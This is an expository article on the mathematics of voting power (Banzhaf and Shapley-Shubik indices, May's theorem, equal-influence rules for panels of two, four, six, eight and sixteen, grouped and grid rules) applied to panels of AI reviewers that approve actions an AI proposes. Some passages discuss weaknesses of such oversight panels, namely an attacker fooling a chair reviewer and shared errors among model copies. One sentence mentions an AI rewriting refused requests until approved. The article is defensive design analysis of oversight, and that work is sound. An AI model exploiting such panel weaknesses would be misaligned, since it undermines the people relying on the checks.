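# Equal voting influence on panels of AI reviewers

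## How voting influence is measured

A review panel is a group of human or AI reviewers who vote on whether to approve an action that an AI system proposes, such as running a command, making a payment or releasing code. Each reviewer votes yes or no, and a voting rule combines the votes into one verdict. A reviewer is decisive if changing only that reviewer's vote would change the verdict. A reviewer's influence, also called voting power, is the probability of being decisive.

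There are practical reasons to want this probability to be about the same for every reviewer. Every reviewer has faults. One may misread a certain kind of request, or an attacker may have found wording that gets past it. If that reviewer's vote settles most verdicts, the panel will have the same faults. A reviewer whose vote can never matter uses time and money, and it misleads the people who rely on the panel about how many checks a proposal must pass before it is executed. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, an analysis of American presidential elections, started from the similar premise that the purpose of a voting system is to give each member some chance, however small, to affect decisions.

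A panel exists to reach correct verdicts, and equal influence does not guarantee them, because equally bad reviewers can also have equal influence. If one reviewer is much more accurate than the rest, limiting it to an equal share of influence can make the verdicts worse.

Political scientists and mathematicians developed the tools for measuring voting influence and have applied them to bodies such as the US Electoral College and the European Union's Council of Ministers. The same mathematics applies unchanged to panels of AI reviewers, because it requires only members, votes and a rule for combining the votes.

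### Voting rules

Let N be the set of the panel's n members, and let S be the set of those who approve a given proposal. Let v(S) = 1 if the panel approves the proposal and v(S) = 0 if it refuses. The function v defines the voting rule by giving the panel's verdict for each of the 2^n possible ways of voting.

Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, set out the most important properties of a voting rule. A rule is monotone if an extra vote for a side never hurts that side, and resolute if it never produces a tie. It is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the verdict, so the rule favors neither approval nor refusal. It is anonymous if the verdict depends only on how many members vote each way.

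Simple majority on a panel with an odd number of members is monotone, resolute, neutral and anonymous. Dictatorship, where one member's vote is the verdict, lacks only anonymity. So a designer who requires only the first three properties has not excluded the most unequal rule.

A winning coalition is a set of members whose vote becomes the panel's decision whenever they all vote the same way. If approval requires more than half the votes, the winning coalitions are the sets S with v(S) = 1. Under a rule that is monotone, resolute and neutral, any two winning coalitions share at least one member. Otherwise, one could vote to approve while the other voted to refuse, and the panel would have to do both.

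### The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

The Banzhaf index of a member is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member is decisive. The other n − 1 members can vote in 2^(n−1) ways, so for member i

β(i) = [1 / 2^(n−1)] × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference inside the sum equals 1 when S cannot carry the proposal alone but can with i's help. In every other case it is 0.

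For the Shapley-Shubik index, imagine the members joining the approving side one at a time, in random order. At some point a losing group becomes a winning one. The index is the share of all n! orderings in which member i is the one who brings this about:

φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where s is the number of members in S. The factorials count orderings: the members of S can stand ahead of i in s! ways, and the remaining members can stand behind in (n − s − 1)! ways. Both formulas add up the same differences and disagree only about how much each one counts. On a panel of five, the Banzhaf index gives every set S a weight of 1/16. The Shapley-Shubik index gives 1/5 to the empty set and to the set of all four others, but, as Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, notes, only 1/30 to a set of two.

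Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the idea behind the Banzhaf index in 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, connect his interest to the founding of the United Nations and the question of how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly. Hardly anyone built on his work. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, started anew, using game theory. They warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias in power that its designers neither intended nor suspected. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer interested in the principle of one person, one vote, reinvented Penrose's approach by counting the voting combinations in which a legislator can change the outcome.

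Shapley and Shubik meant something different by power than Penrose and Banzhaf did. The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, so its values always add up to 1. Penrose and Banzhaf meant each member's influence over whether a proposal passes, expressed as a probability. These probabilities need not add up to any fixed total. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, illustrate the difference with a committee of three. Each member has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 under simple majority and 1/4 under unanimity, so the change of rule halves everyone's influence. The Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 in both cases.

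The Banzhaf index usually suits a review panel better than the Shapley-Shubik index because reviewers have no prize to share. Napel recommends the Banzhaf index when an outsider makes yes-or-no proposals without adjusting them to the voters' preferences, and the Shapley-Shubik index when the voters' preferences vary along some scale and shape the proposal. An AI system that keeps rewriting a refused request until the panel approves it would fall somewhere between these cases.

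The term "Banzhaf index" is ambiguous, because many authors also use it for the Banzhaf values divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Napel warns that these rescaled values can no longer be interpreted as probabilities. They can be used to compare two members under one rule, but not to show whether a change of rule has reduced everyone's influence.

### Why weight is not influence

Suppose a panel gives its members A, B and C 49, 49 and 2 votes, and approves a proposal that gets at least 51. A and B can vote in four ways. If both approve, the proposal already has 98 votes without C, and if both refuse, C's 2 votes are too few to pass it. In the other two cases, one approves and the other refuses, so the proposal has 49 votes and C decides the outcome. C is therefore decisive in two cases out of four, which gives it a Banzhaf index of 1/2 even though it holds only 2% of the votes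 (own calculation).

A's vote decides the outcome when exactly one of B and C approves. If both approve, their 51 votes pass the proposal without A, and if neither does, A's 49 votes are not enough. A is therefore also decisive in 1/2 of cases, and so is B, whose position is the same. Any two members can pass a proposal and no member can do so alone, so the rule is equivalent to simple majority. In each of the six orderings, the second member to join completes the winning coalition, which gives every member a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. The mathematics blog post *Voting power* uses the same weights and gives a Banzhaf index of 1/3 rather than 1/2 because it uses the rescaled version.

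If a single vote moves from C to A, the weights become 50, 49 and 1, and the quota is still 51 (own calculation). B and C together now have 50 votes, one short of the quota. A is decisive unless both of the others refuse, which is three of the four cases, so its index is 3/4. B is decisive only when A approves and C refuses, and C only when A approves and B refuses, so each has an index of 1/4. B's influence has halved although its weight is unchanged, and its 49 votes now give it the same influence as C's one vote gives C.

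A completes the winning coalition in the four orderings where A does not come first, and B and C each do so in one. The Shapley-Shubik values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf values, rescaled to add up to 1, are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the two indices disagree here even about relative influence.

Moving that one vote also means the rule is no longer neutral between approval and refusal. When A votes against B and C, the weights split 50 to 50 and neither side reaches 51. The verdict is then refusal whichever side wanted it, so A now has a veto.

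A neutral rule can be just as lopsided. Dhar and colleagues describe a panel of four in which member a prevails unless the other three all vote the other way. This is simple majority with a casting vote for member a. The Banzhaf index is 3/4 for a and 1/4 for each of the others, and the Shapley-Shubik value is 1/2 for a and 1/6 for each of the others.

A member can have a vote but no influence, as Luxembourg did in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover give the Banzhaf index as 5/16 for each large country, 3/16 each for Belgium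 and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

Luxembourg had no influence, yet it was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions. Penrose had shown that if all combinations of votes are equally likely, a member with an influence index of β has a 1/2 + β/2 chance of getting the outcome it votes for. A member with no influence therefore still gets its way half the time by luck. France, with an index of 5/16, got its way in 42 of the 64 divisions. How often a reviewer agrees with the panel's verdict is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes.

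### Influence under simple majority

Simple majority with one vote each is anonymous, so every member has the same Banzhaf index and it is enough to find one of them. (Anonymity is sufficient for this but not necessary. Dhar and colleagues show that some rules which are not anonymous also give everyone the same index.) Let n be odd. A member is decisive exactly when the other n − 1 members split evenly, with (n − 1)/2 on each side. They can do this in C(n−1, (n−1)/2) ways, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Since they can vote in 2^(n−1) ways altogether, each member's influence is

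C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1).

For larger panels there is a convenient approximation. Write n − 1 = 2k, so that the expression becomes (2k)! / (k! × k! × 2^(2k)). Stirling's formula replaces m! by √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. The powers of k, e and 2 then cancel, which leaves 1/√(πk), or √(2/(π(n − 1))). When n is large, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters, and the influence of one member is roughly √(2/(πn)). The approximation is already decent for panels of a realistic size (own calculation):

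| Members | Exact influence | Decimal value | √(2/(πn)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/4 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 6/16 | 0.375 | 0.357 |
| 9 | 70/256 | 0.273 | 0.266 |

Each member's influence falls with the square root of the panel's size. Tripling a panel from three to nine members leaves each original member with somewhat more than half their previous influence. On large panels, halving each member's influence requires four times as many members.

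No voting rule gives members more influence on average than simple majority, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) explain in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*. By Penrose's relation, average influence is highest when members' average chance of getting their way is highest. For any pattern of votes, the verdict that the larger side wants satisfies the most members, and simple majority always picks it. A panel with an odd number of members can therefore give them equal influence without lowering the average. This result depends on all patterns of votes being equally likely.

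### Formal and real influence

Every Banzhaf value above measures formal influence, which is computed from the voting rule alone, as if all members voted independently and each were equally likely to vote either way. Real influence is the probability of being decisive given how the members actually tend to vote, including their tendency to agree. Banzhaf made much the same distinction between the power inherent in a system's rules and a voter's actual ability to affect a particular election. He also quotes *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, in which New York's highest court distinguished the power a legislator has "in theory" from the power he has "in fact" and made theoretical power the legal test. Both formal and real influence cover only the direct effect of a vote while the other votes stay the same, so neither includes persuasion.

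Formal influence depends heavily on the assumption that each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject a proposal. Suppose nine reviewers decide by simple majority and each independently approves 90% of proposals, as might happen if most requests are harmless. A reviewer is decisive only when the other eight split four to four. The chance of this is 70 × 0.9^4 × 0.1^4, or about 0.005, compared with a formal influence of 0.273 (own calculation). The measure also assumes that reviewers vote independently. If two members of a panel of three always vote alike, the third is never decisive, whatever the formula gives.

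In an intermediate case, every member approves a given proposal with the same probability p, which varies between proposals and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The votes are then not independent overall, because one approval is evidence that p is high. Napel notes that under this assumption the probability of being decisive equals the Shapley-Shubik index, so each of nine members under simple majority has an influence of 1/9 instead of 0.273. Felsenthal and Machover object that the assumption in effect treats voters as identical clones, so the result no longer measures the voting rule alone. Treating voters as clones may be accurate, however, for a panel of several copies of one AI model.

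The formal assumptions can fail badly in real elections. If a million voters chose independently and at even odds, the margin between two candidates would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point, but real elections of that size are seldom so close. The assumptions also imply that the percentage margin shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues examined state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and found that the best fit was n^(−0.16), a much slower decline.

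Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found a similarly weak relation in American legislative elections and European national ones. To test the explanation, they removed the national swing from the presidential results and reassigned congressional districts to states at random. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if votes were independent. Shared shifts in opinion across a state, a region or the country had kept the real margins wide, and AI reviewers can likewise share errors.

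Gelman and colleagues conclude that the standard indices give wrong answers about who has power in real elections. Felsenthal and Machover would not dispute this about actual power. They compare equal formal influence to equality before the law, "a formal rather than empirical equality", which nobody expects to produce equal results. Their position has some merit, because real influence is awkward to equalise. Gelman and colleagues point out that doing so after the 2000 presidential election would have meant cutting the weight of New Mexico, where the vote was close, and raising that of Massachusetts, where it was not, with further changes whenever local politics shifted.

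A review panel is easier to study than an electorate because it may vote thousands of times, with every vote on record. Its operator can therefore count how often each member was decisive. The count holds only for the members and kinds of proposal it covered, so replacing one of the models requires a new count.

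## Panels of two, four and eight that must always decide

Simple majority gives every reviewer the same influence when the panel has an odd number of members, but an even panel can tie. A designer can add or remove a reviewer to prevent this, but a panel can also become even by accident, for instance when one of five models fails to answer in time. If the system must then either act or not act, it needs a rule for two votes against two. The easy rules favor one verdict or give one reviewer extra influence, and for some panel sizes no better rule exists.

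### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when members may abstain and the panel may tie, simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give exactly one result for every pattern of votes, and it must be anonymous and neutral. It must also be positively responsive, meaning that if the result is a tie or an approval and one member moves toward approval, the result must be approval.

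Hansen (2009) gives the proof in a presentation of the same title. Suppose equal numbers of members vote to approve and to refuse, and the panel approves. If every vote is reversed, the panel must refuse, by neutrality. But each side still has the same number of votes, so by anonymity the panel must still approve, which is a contradiction. The panel therefore cannot approve, and by the same reasoning it cannot refuse, so the result must be a tie.

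Next, suppose approvals lead by one. If one approving member abstained instead, the votes would split evenly and the panel would tie. Positive responsiveness then requires the panel to approve when that member switches back to approval. Repeating this step shows that the panel approves at every larger lead, and by neutrality it refuses whenever refusals lead.

None of the conditions is redundant, because for each one Hansen gives a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three. For example, counting one member's vote twice violates only anonymity, and requiring twice as many approvals as refusals violates only neutrality.

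An even panel can always split evenly, and every anonymous and neutral rule must sometimes tie as a result. No rule for an even panel can therefore be anonymous, neutral and resolute, meaning that it always picks a single winner. Xia (2022) remarks in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that this incompatibility is so basic, and its proof so short, that it has no name. Xia describes two common ways of breaking ties, which are following a fixed order of the options, which gives up neutrality, and following a particular voter, which gives up anonymity.

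An odd panel can have the same problem when there are more than two options. Xia cites the economist Hervé Moulin's result that, when voters rank all the options, the three properties conflict exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1. With two options, they conflict when the number of voters is even. They also conflict when three reviewers rank three candidate patches, because the rankings can form a cycle in which each patch comes first once, second once and third once.

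### Equal influence without anonymity

Equal influence does not require anonymity, so an even panel might still achieve it. In February 2026, Dhar and colleagues settled which panel sizes allow equal influence under a monotone, neutral and resolute rule. With more than one reviewer, such a rule can give all n reviewers equal Shapley-Shubik indices exactly when n is not a power of 2. Equal Banzhaf indices are possible for every panel size except 2, 4 and 8.

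Equal influence is also a weaker demand than equal roles. Packel's *Transitive permutation groups and equipotent voting rules* shows that if equal roles replace anonymity in May's theorem, simple majority is no longer the only possible rule. *Equitable voting rules* (2018) studies rules of this kind. The question of which even panels allow them, known as Isbell's problem, still appears as a conjecture in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026).

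On a panel of two, every rule that is resolute, neutral and monotone makes one reviewer a dictator. If reviewer 1 approves a proposal and reviewer 2 refuses it, the panel must still reach a verdict because the rule is resolute. If it approves, it must also approve when both reviewers do, by monotonicity. It must then refuse when reviewer 1 refuses and reviewer 2 approves, and when both refuse, by neutrality. The verdict therefore always matches reviewer 1's vote. If the panel instead refuses in the first case, the same reasoning makes reviewer 2 the dictator. These are the only two possible rules, and each gives one reviewer an index of 1 and the other an index of 0. So if an operator has two models check each proposal under a fixed rule that always decides and favors neither verdict, one model's vote never affects the outcome.

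### Counting the even splits

Larger panels have too many possible rules for this kind of inspection, but a counting argument excludes many of them. The argument concerns a stricter kind of equality, defined in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric* (Bhatnagar, 2019). A rule is unbiased if all members have the same influence whenever they vote independently with the same approval rate p, whatever p is. The Banzhaf index measures influence only at p = 1/2, and the Shapley-Shubik index averages it uniformly over p from 0 to 1, so an unbiased rule equalizes both indices. This definition also suits review panels, since few of them will approve exactly half of what they see.

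At approval rate p, a member's influence on a panel of n is a sum of terms p^k × (1 − p)^(n−1−k), each multiplied by the number of ways exactly k of the other members can approve and leave this member decisive. Two members have equal influence at every p only if these numbers match for every k. Dhar and colleagues derive a simpler test from this: a rule is unbiased exactly when all members belong to the same number of winning coalitions of each size.

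Apply the test to coalitions of half the panel. There are C(n, n/2) sets of that size, and each faces its complement, the set of all the other members, in an even split. Since the rule is neutral and resolute, exactly one of the two wins. So half of the sets are winning coalitions. Each contains n/2 of the n members, so an average member belongs to half of the winning ones, which is a quarter of all half-size sets. In an unbiased rule every member belongs to exactly that many. The number must be whole, so C(n, n/2) must be divisible by 4 (own calculation for the figures):

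| Members | Half-size sets | One quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 70 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 252 | 63 |
| 12 | 924 | 231 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 3,217.5 |

The count excludes unbiased rules only on panels whose size is a power of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The number of times 2 divides C(n, n/2) equals the number of 1s in n/2 when written in binary. If n is a power of 2, then so is n/2, which has a single 1, so C(n, n/2) is even but not divisible by 4. For every other even n, n/2 has at least two 1s, so C(n, n/2) is divisible by 4.

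### Six reviewers with equal influence

A panel of six passes the test and has an unbiased rule. Reviewers a, b, c, d and e sit in that order around a table, so that e and a are also neighbors, and f sits in the center. Any side with four or more votes wins. In a three-three split, f's side wins if f's two allies sit next to each other, and otherwise the other side wins.

The ten winning triples are abf, bcf, cdf, def, aef, abd, bce, acd, bde and ace. Each reviewer appears in five of them. Any two triples share a member, as winning coalitions must.

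A reviewer's Banzhaf index is the share of the 32 ways the other five can vote in which that reviewer's vote decides the outcome. The vote can be decisive only if two or three of the others approve. If two approve, it is decisive when it completes a winning triple, which happens in five cases. If three approve, it is decisive in the five cases out of ten where those three are not already a winning triple. The index is therefore 10/32 = 5/16, or about 0.313 (own calculation). At approval rate p, the same count gives an influence of 5p²(1 − p)². If the reviewers approve 90% of proposals, this falls to about 0.04, but it falls equally for all six.

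Giving f a casting vote instead would raise f's index to 5/8 and lower everyone else's to 1/4, but the average would still be 5/16 (own calculation). So with six members, the equal rule doesn't reduce overall influence. It also gives each reviewer exactly as much influence as they would have under simple majority on a panel of seven.

*A New Proof of Monjardet's Median Theorem* (Loeb, 2017) gives a geometric version which shows that f has no special position, although the round-table description seems to give it one. An icosahedron is a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Each reviewer gets two opposite corners, and a coalition wins if it holds all three corners of some face. Opposite faces belong to the same three reviewers, so the 20 faces yield ten triples. The solid can be rotated to move any pair of opposite corners to the place of any other pair, so all six reviewers have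 the same role.

Weighted votes cannot produce this rule. Each reviewer belongs to five winning triples and five losing ones, so the ten winning triples have the same total weight as the ten losing ones, whatever the weights. But under weighted voting every winning triple would have to outweigh every losing one, which would make the winning total larger (own calculation). An operator would therefore have to program the seating pattern or store the list of triples.

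The rule is also hard to justify to anyone affected by it. Reviewers a, b and f win against c, d and e, but a, c and f lose to b, d and e. Neither the proposal nor the quality of the reviewers explains the difference. A casting vote at least lets the operator favor the reviewer with the best record.

Dhar and colleagues extend the idea to every even panel whose size is not a power of 2. One member sits in the center and the other n − 1 sit around the table. When the vote splits evenly, the member in the center has n/2 − 1 allies. Repeatedly shifting the set of allies by one seat gives n − 1 different sets before the original returns, because n/2 − 1 and n − 1 have no common divisor above 1. The possible sets of allies therefore fall into families of n − 1, and each seat appears equally often within a family.

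When n is even but not a power of 2, the number of families is even, so the designer can let the center's side win for half of them and lose for the rest. The winning sets that include the center then make up exactly a quarter of all half-size sets. The rotation divides the remaining places in winning sets equally among the outer members, so each of them is also in a quarter. A panel of six has two families, the neighboring pairs and the separated pairs. A panel of ten has 126 sets of four allies in 14 families of nine, and seven of those families win. A panel of eight has 35 sets of three allies in five families of seven, and five families cannot be divided into equal halves (own calculation for ten and eight).

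### Four reviewers and a chair

A panel of four has 12 possible monotone, neutral and resolute rules, according to OEIS's *Number of self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Four are dictatorships. Another four use a simple majority of three members and ignore the fourth. The last four use a simple majority of all the members, with one as a chair who breaks ties. Loeb treats rules that differ only in how the members are labeled as the same type, and the chair rule is the only type for four members in which everyone's vote can matter.

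The chair is decisive unless the other three all vote alike, and each of the others is decisive only when the remaining two both oppose the chair. This is why the Banzhaf index under this rule is 3/4 for the chair and 1/4 for each of the others.

If every member independently approves with probability p, the chair's influence is 3p(1 − p) and each other member's is p(1 − p) (own calculation). The chair therefore has three times as much influence as any other member at every approval rate except 0 and 1. An attacker who can fool the chair needs only one of the other three reviewers to approve.

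### Why the indices disagree about sixteen

The argument about half-size sets excludes unbiased rules, but a rule could be biased and still have equal Shapley-Shubik or Banzhaf indices. To deal with these cases, Dhar and colleagues express both indices through the winning coalitions that a member belongs to. Let w(k) be the number of winning coalitions of size k that include member i. For a neutral and resolute rule,

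φ(i) = −1 + (2/n) × Σ w(k) / C(n−1, k−1),

β(i) = −1 + (1/2^(n−2)) × Σ w(k),

where both sums run over k from 1 to n.

Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 1, so if they are equal each must be 1/n. Putting this into the first formula and rearranging gives

2 × Σ w(k) / C(n−1, k−1) = n + 1.

On a panel of four, the denominators are 1, 3, 3 and 1, so multiplying by 3 turns the equation into 2 × [3w(1) + w(2) + w(3) + 3w(4)] = 15. No rule can satisfy this, because the left side is even and the right side is odd (own calculation). The same contradiction arises whenever the panel size is a power of 2, because all the denominators are then odd. On a panel of eight, for example, they are 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1. Multiplying through by all of them again makes the left side even and the right side odd. This result is stronger than the one about unbiased rules because it excludes equal Shapley-Shubik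 indices even if the members' influence differs at particular approval rates.

The Banzhaf formula has no such denominators. It depends on how many winning coalitions a member belongs to, not on their sizes. A member who belongs to fewer half-size winning coalitions than the others can therefore make up the difference with winning coalitions of another size. A panel of 16 has enough coalitions for this to work. Dhar and colleagues take the rules for panels of 16, 32, 64 and so on from a construction the mathematician Aaron Meyerowitz published in 1995.

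However, equal influence on a panel of 16 has two drawbacks. Any rule with equal Banzhaf indices must sometimes let seven or fewer reviewers overrule nine or more, and this lowers average influence. If every majority prevailed, each member would belong to the same number of winning coalitions larger than eight. Equal indices would then require each member to belong to the same number of winning coalitions of exactly eight, which is impossible.

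This equality also fails at nearly all approval rates. No rule on 16 members is unbiased, so at least two members must have different influence at some approval rate p. The difference between their influences is a polynomial in p of degree at most 15, so it is zero at no more than 15 values of p (own calculation). One of these is 1/2, where the Banzhaf index applies. Equal Banzhaf indices on 16 members are therefore of little practical value for a panel that approves most of what it sees.

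### Why eight fails, and by how little

Panels of four and eight offer less room for trading coalitions of different sizes. On a panel of four, a member who can win alone is a dictator. If no member can, every coalition of three wins, and equal influence would again require each member to belong to one and a half winning pairs, which is impossible.

According to OEIS, there are 229,809,982,112 monotone, neutral and resolute rules for eight members. Dhar and colleagues divide them by the size of the smallest winning coalition instead of listing them. If one member can win alone, that member is a dictator, and if no coalition smaller than four wins, the argument about half-size sets applies. The remaining cases are those where the smallest winning coalition has two or three members.

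Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 can win together. Of the 128 winning coalitions, 64 contain both. The other 64 contain exactly one of them, since any two winning coalitions must overlap, and equal influence requires that 32 contain reviewer 1 and 32 contain reviewer 2. Reviewers 1 and 2 therefore each belong to 96 winning coalitions, and so must every other reviewer. Reviewer 3 can appear in a winning coalition only alongside 1 or 2, and exactly 96 coalitions meet that condition. All of them must therefore win, including the pair of 1 and 3. By the same reasoning for reviewer 4, the pair of 2 and 4 must also win. But these two pairs do not overlap, so they cannot both be winning coalitions.

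Now suppose the smallest winning coalition has three members. Adding up the sizes of all winning coalitions in two ways shows that there must be either six winning triples or two. If there are six, each reviewer must belong to 80 winning coalitions. But for a reviewer outside a given winning triple, that number must be 16 plus a multiple of 6, which is impossible because 64 is not a multiple of 6. If there are two, the triples share either two members or one. If they share two, there must be a third winning triple, contradicting the count of two. If they share one, monotonicity is violated.

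The theorem shows that exact equality is impossible on a panel of eight, but not how close such a panel can come to it. Any monotone, neutral and resolute rule can be turned into any other by a series of exchanges, each replacing a winning set with its complement. An exchange changes the number of winning coalitions that include each member by exactly one, so these numbers all switch between odd and even together. Under a dictatorship on three or more members they are all even. Under any other rule they are therefore all odd or all even, and any two that differ do so by at least 2. By the Banzhaf formula, unequal indices then differ by at least 1/2 on a panel of four and at least 1/32 on a panel of eight (own calculation).

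The chair rule reaches the minimum for four. For eight, a modified round table reaches it (own calculation). Seven reviewers sit around the table and the eighth sits in the center. Any side with five or more votes wins. In a four-four split, the center has three allies, and the center's side wins only when their seats form one of 17 triples. These are two complete families of seven triples, plus three triples of neighboring seats (1-2-3, 3-4-5 and 6-7-1). The reviewers in seats 1 and 3 then each belong to 19 winning coalitions of four, and the other six reviewers each belong to 17. Under any rule on eight members where every majority prevails, a member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions of four that include that member, divided by 64. The index is therefore 19/64, or 0.297, for the reviewers in seats 1 and 3, and 17/64, or 0.266, for the other six.

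With a chair on the same panel, the figures would be 35/64 for the chair and 15/64 for everyone else. Exactly equal influence is impossible on panels of four and eight, but the two cases differ greatly in practice. A panel of four must either give one member three times the influence of the others or ignore somebody, but a panel of eight can come so close to equality that differences in how its reviewers vote will usually matter more than the rule.

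### What the theorem assumes

Dhar and colleagues' results apply to a fixed rule that uses no chance, never ties and treats both verdicts alike. Each way of giving four reviewers equal influence breaks one of these conditions. Refusing every proposal that lacks a majority treats the reviewers alike but favors refusal. Tossing a coin after a two-two split introduces chance, and rotating the chair among the reviewers means the rule is no longer fixed.

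A panel can also refer a tied case to a person. The four models then have equal influence, but the person is in effect a fifth member of a panel that decides by simple majority, and their vote matters only when the models split two to two.

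## Panels divided into smaller groups

The round-table rule gives six reviewers the same role, but the verdict still depends on who votes with whom. The same can happen when a panel is divided into groups, which is a much more familiar arrangement. An operator might group reviewers by specialism or by the model they run on, let each group vote, and adopt the verdict that most groups reach. Grouping also changes how many reviewers it takes to settle a verdict, and so how many must make the same mistake for the panel to make it.

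### Nine reviewers in three groups

The main example in *Equitable voting rules* divides nine voters into three groups of three. Each group decides by simple majority, and the panel adopts the verdict that at least two groups reach. France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States use variants of this rule in their elections.

Suppose reviewers 1 to 5 approve a proposal and reviewers 6 to 9 refuse it. The first group approves unanimously and the second by two votes to one, so the panel approves. If reviewers 5 and 9 swap votes, there are still five approvals and four refusals, but the second and third groups each refuse by two votes to one, so the panel refuses. The rule is therefore not anonymous, because the result depends on which reviewers approve as well as how many.

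Even so, no reviewer has a special position. Some ways of rearranging the reviewers among the places on the panel never change the verdict, however they vote. A rule is equitable if, for any two members, at least one of these rearrangements puts the first in the place of the second. In the example, reviewers 1 and 2 can trade places. Reviewer 1 can take reviewer 4's place if the whole first group trades places with the whole second group, which works only because the groups are the same size. A panel whose chair has a casting vote is not equitable, because any rearrangement that moves the chair can change the verdict.

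Reviewers with equal roles have equal influence. Relabelling the reviewers, without changing the panel's decision rule, turns every pattern of votes in which reviewer 1 is decisive into one in which reviewer 4 is decisive, with the same number of approvals. The two reviewers therefore have the same influence at every approval rate.

Members with equal influence can still have different roles. Bhatnagar describes a rule for 11 members in which each is linked to four others in an irregular network. If any member and all four of its neighbors agree, those five win. Otherwise, a simple majority decides. All 11 members have equal influence at every approval rate, but an exhaustive computer check found that any rearrangement of the members changes the rule.

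Equal roles also leave more room for manipulation than anonymity does. Under an anonymous rule, the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which place. Under an equitable rule, a reviewer has no reason to prefer one place to another before the other places are filled, but may care a lot about who is in the same group. Someone who chooses the groups and can predict the votes can exploit this. For example, if five reviewers will approve and four will refuse, putting two of the four in one group and two in another makes the panel refuse.

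A reviewer in the grouped panel is decisive when the other two members of the group split and the other two groups reach opposite verdicts. Each event has a probability of 1/2, so the Banzhaf index is 1/4, or 64/256. Under a simple majority of all nine reviewers, it is 70/256 (own calculation). Influence is lower in the grouped panel because four reviewers can defeat five if they hold two seats in each of two groups, as 27 of the 126 possible sets of four do. Since the four can favor either verdict, the smaller side wins in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns.

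### How few reviewers can win

As a panel grows, the share of its members needed to win can become much smaller. Suppose 81 reviewers form three divisions, each division has three sections, and so on down to groups of three. Two out of three are enough at each of the four levels, so 2^4 = 16 reviewers can outvote the other 65. *Equitable voting rules* proves that, on a panel of n members, equitable rules built from majorities of majorities need at least n^(log 2 / log 3) votes to win, or about n^0.63. Panels divided into threes at every level, as in this example, can win with exactly that many.

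Cross-committee consensus, another rule from the same paper, puts every member on two committees. For example, 25 reviewers can be arranged in a five-by-five grid, with each row and each column forming a committee. If all the members of some row and all the members of some column vote the same way, the panel adopts their verdict. Otherwise, a simple majority of all 25 decides. The paper's example is a university where the rows are departments and the columns are university-wide committees.

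Two row-and-column pairs can never win with opposite verdicts, because the row of one pair always crosses the column of the other, and the reviewer at the crossing has only one vote. The rule is equitable because reordering the rows or the columns never changes the verdict, and reordering both can move any reviewer to any position. In a five-by-five grid, a row and a column share one reviewer, so nine reviewers can defeat the other sixteen. In general, a square grid of n reviewers has winning coalitions of 2√n − 1 reviewers.

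The table compares the smallest number of reviewers who can guarantee a win under these rules with the lower limit for any equitable rule (own calculation). A panel of 25 is divided into five groups of five.

| Reviewers | Simple majority | Groups | Row and column | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 81 | 41 | 16 | 17 | 9 |

Grids and equal groups don't work for a panel of 23, because 23 is prime. The longest-run rule works for a panel of any size. The reviewers sit in a circle, and the longest unbroken run of identical votes decides the verdict. If no single run is longest, simple majority decides. On a panel of 23, the nine reviewers in seats 1 to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can always defeat the other fourteen by voting alike, because they have a run of at least six and the others can have runs of four at most. The same construction proves that, for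 every panel size n, an equitable and neutral rule exists with winning coalitions of about 2√n members, although this rule can tie on an even panel.

No equitable rule can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. Suppose the n members sit in a circle and rotating them never changes the verdict. If a coalition S wins, the members sitting k seats along from those in S also form a winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions overlap, so S must contain two members exactly k seats apart. This holds for all n values of k, including zero, where a member is paired with itself. A coalition of s members has only s² ordered pairs, so s² must be at least n. For rules without this circular symmetry, the proof replaces rotations with relabellings of the members that never change the verdict. Exactly 1/n of these send any given member to any other given member, which leads to the same inequality.

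Bhatnagar proved the same limit assuming only that members have equal influence at every approval rate. Let m be the number of smallest winning coalitions and k their size. Equal influence requires each of the n members to belong to the same number of these coalitions, mk/n. The k members of any one of them then have mk²/n memberships in total. Each of the m coalitions must share a member with this one, so mk²/n is at least m, and k² is at least n.

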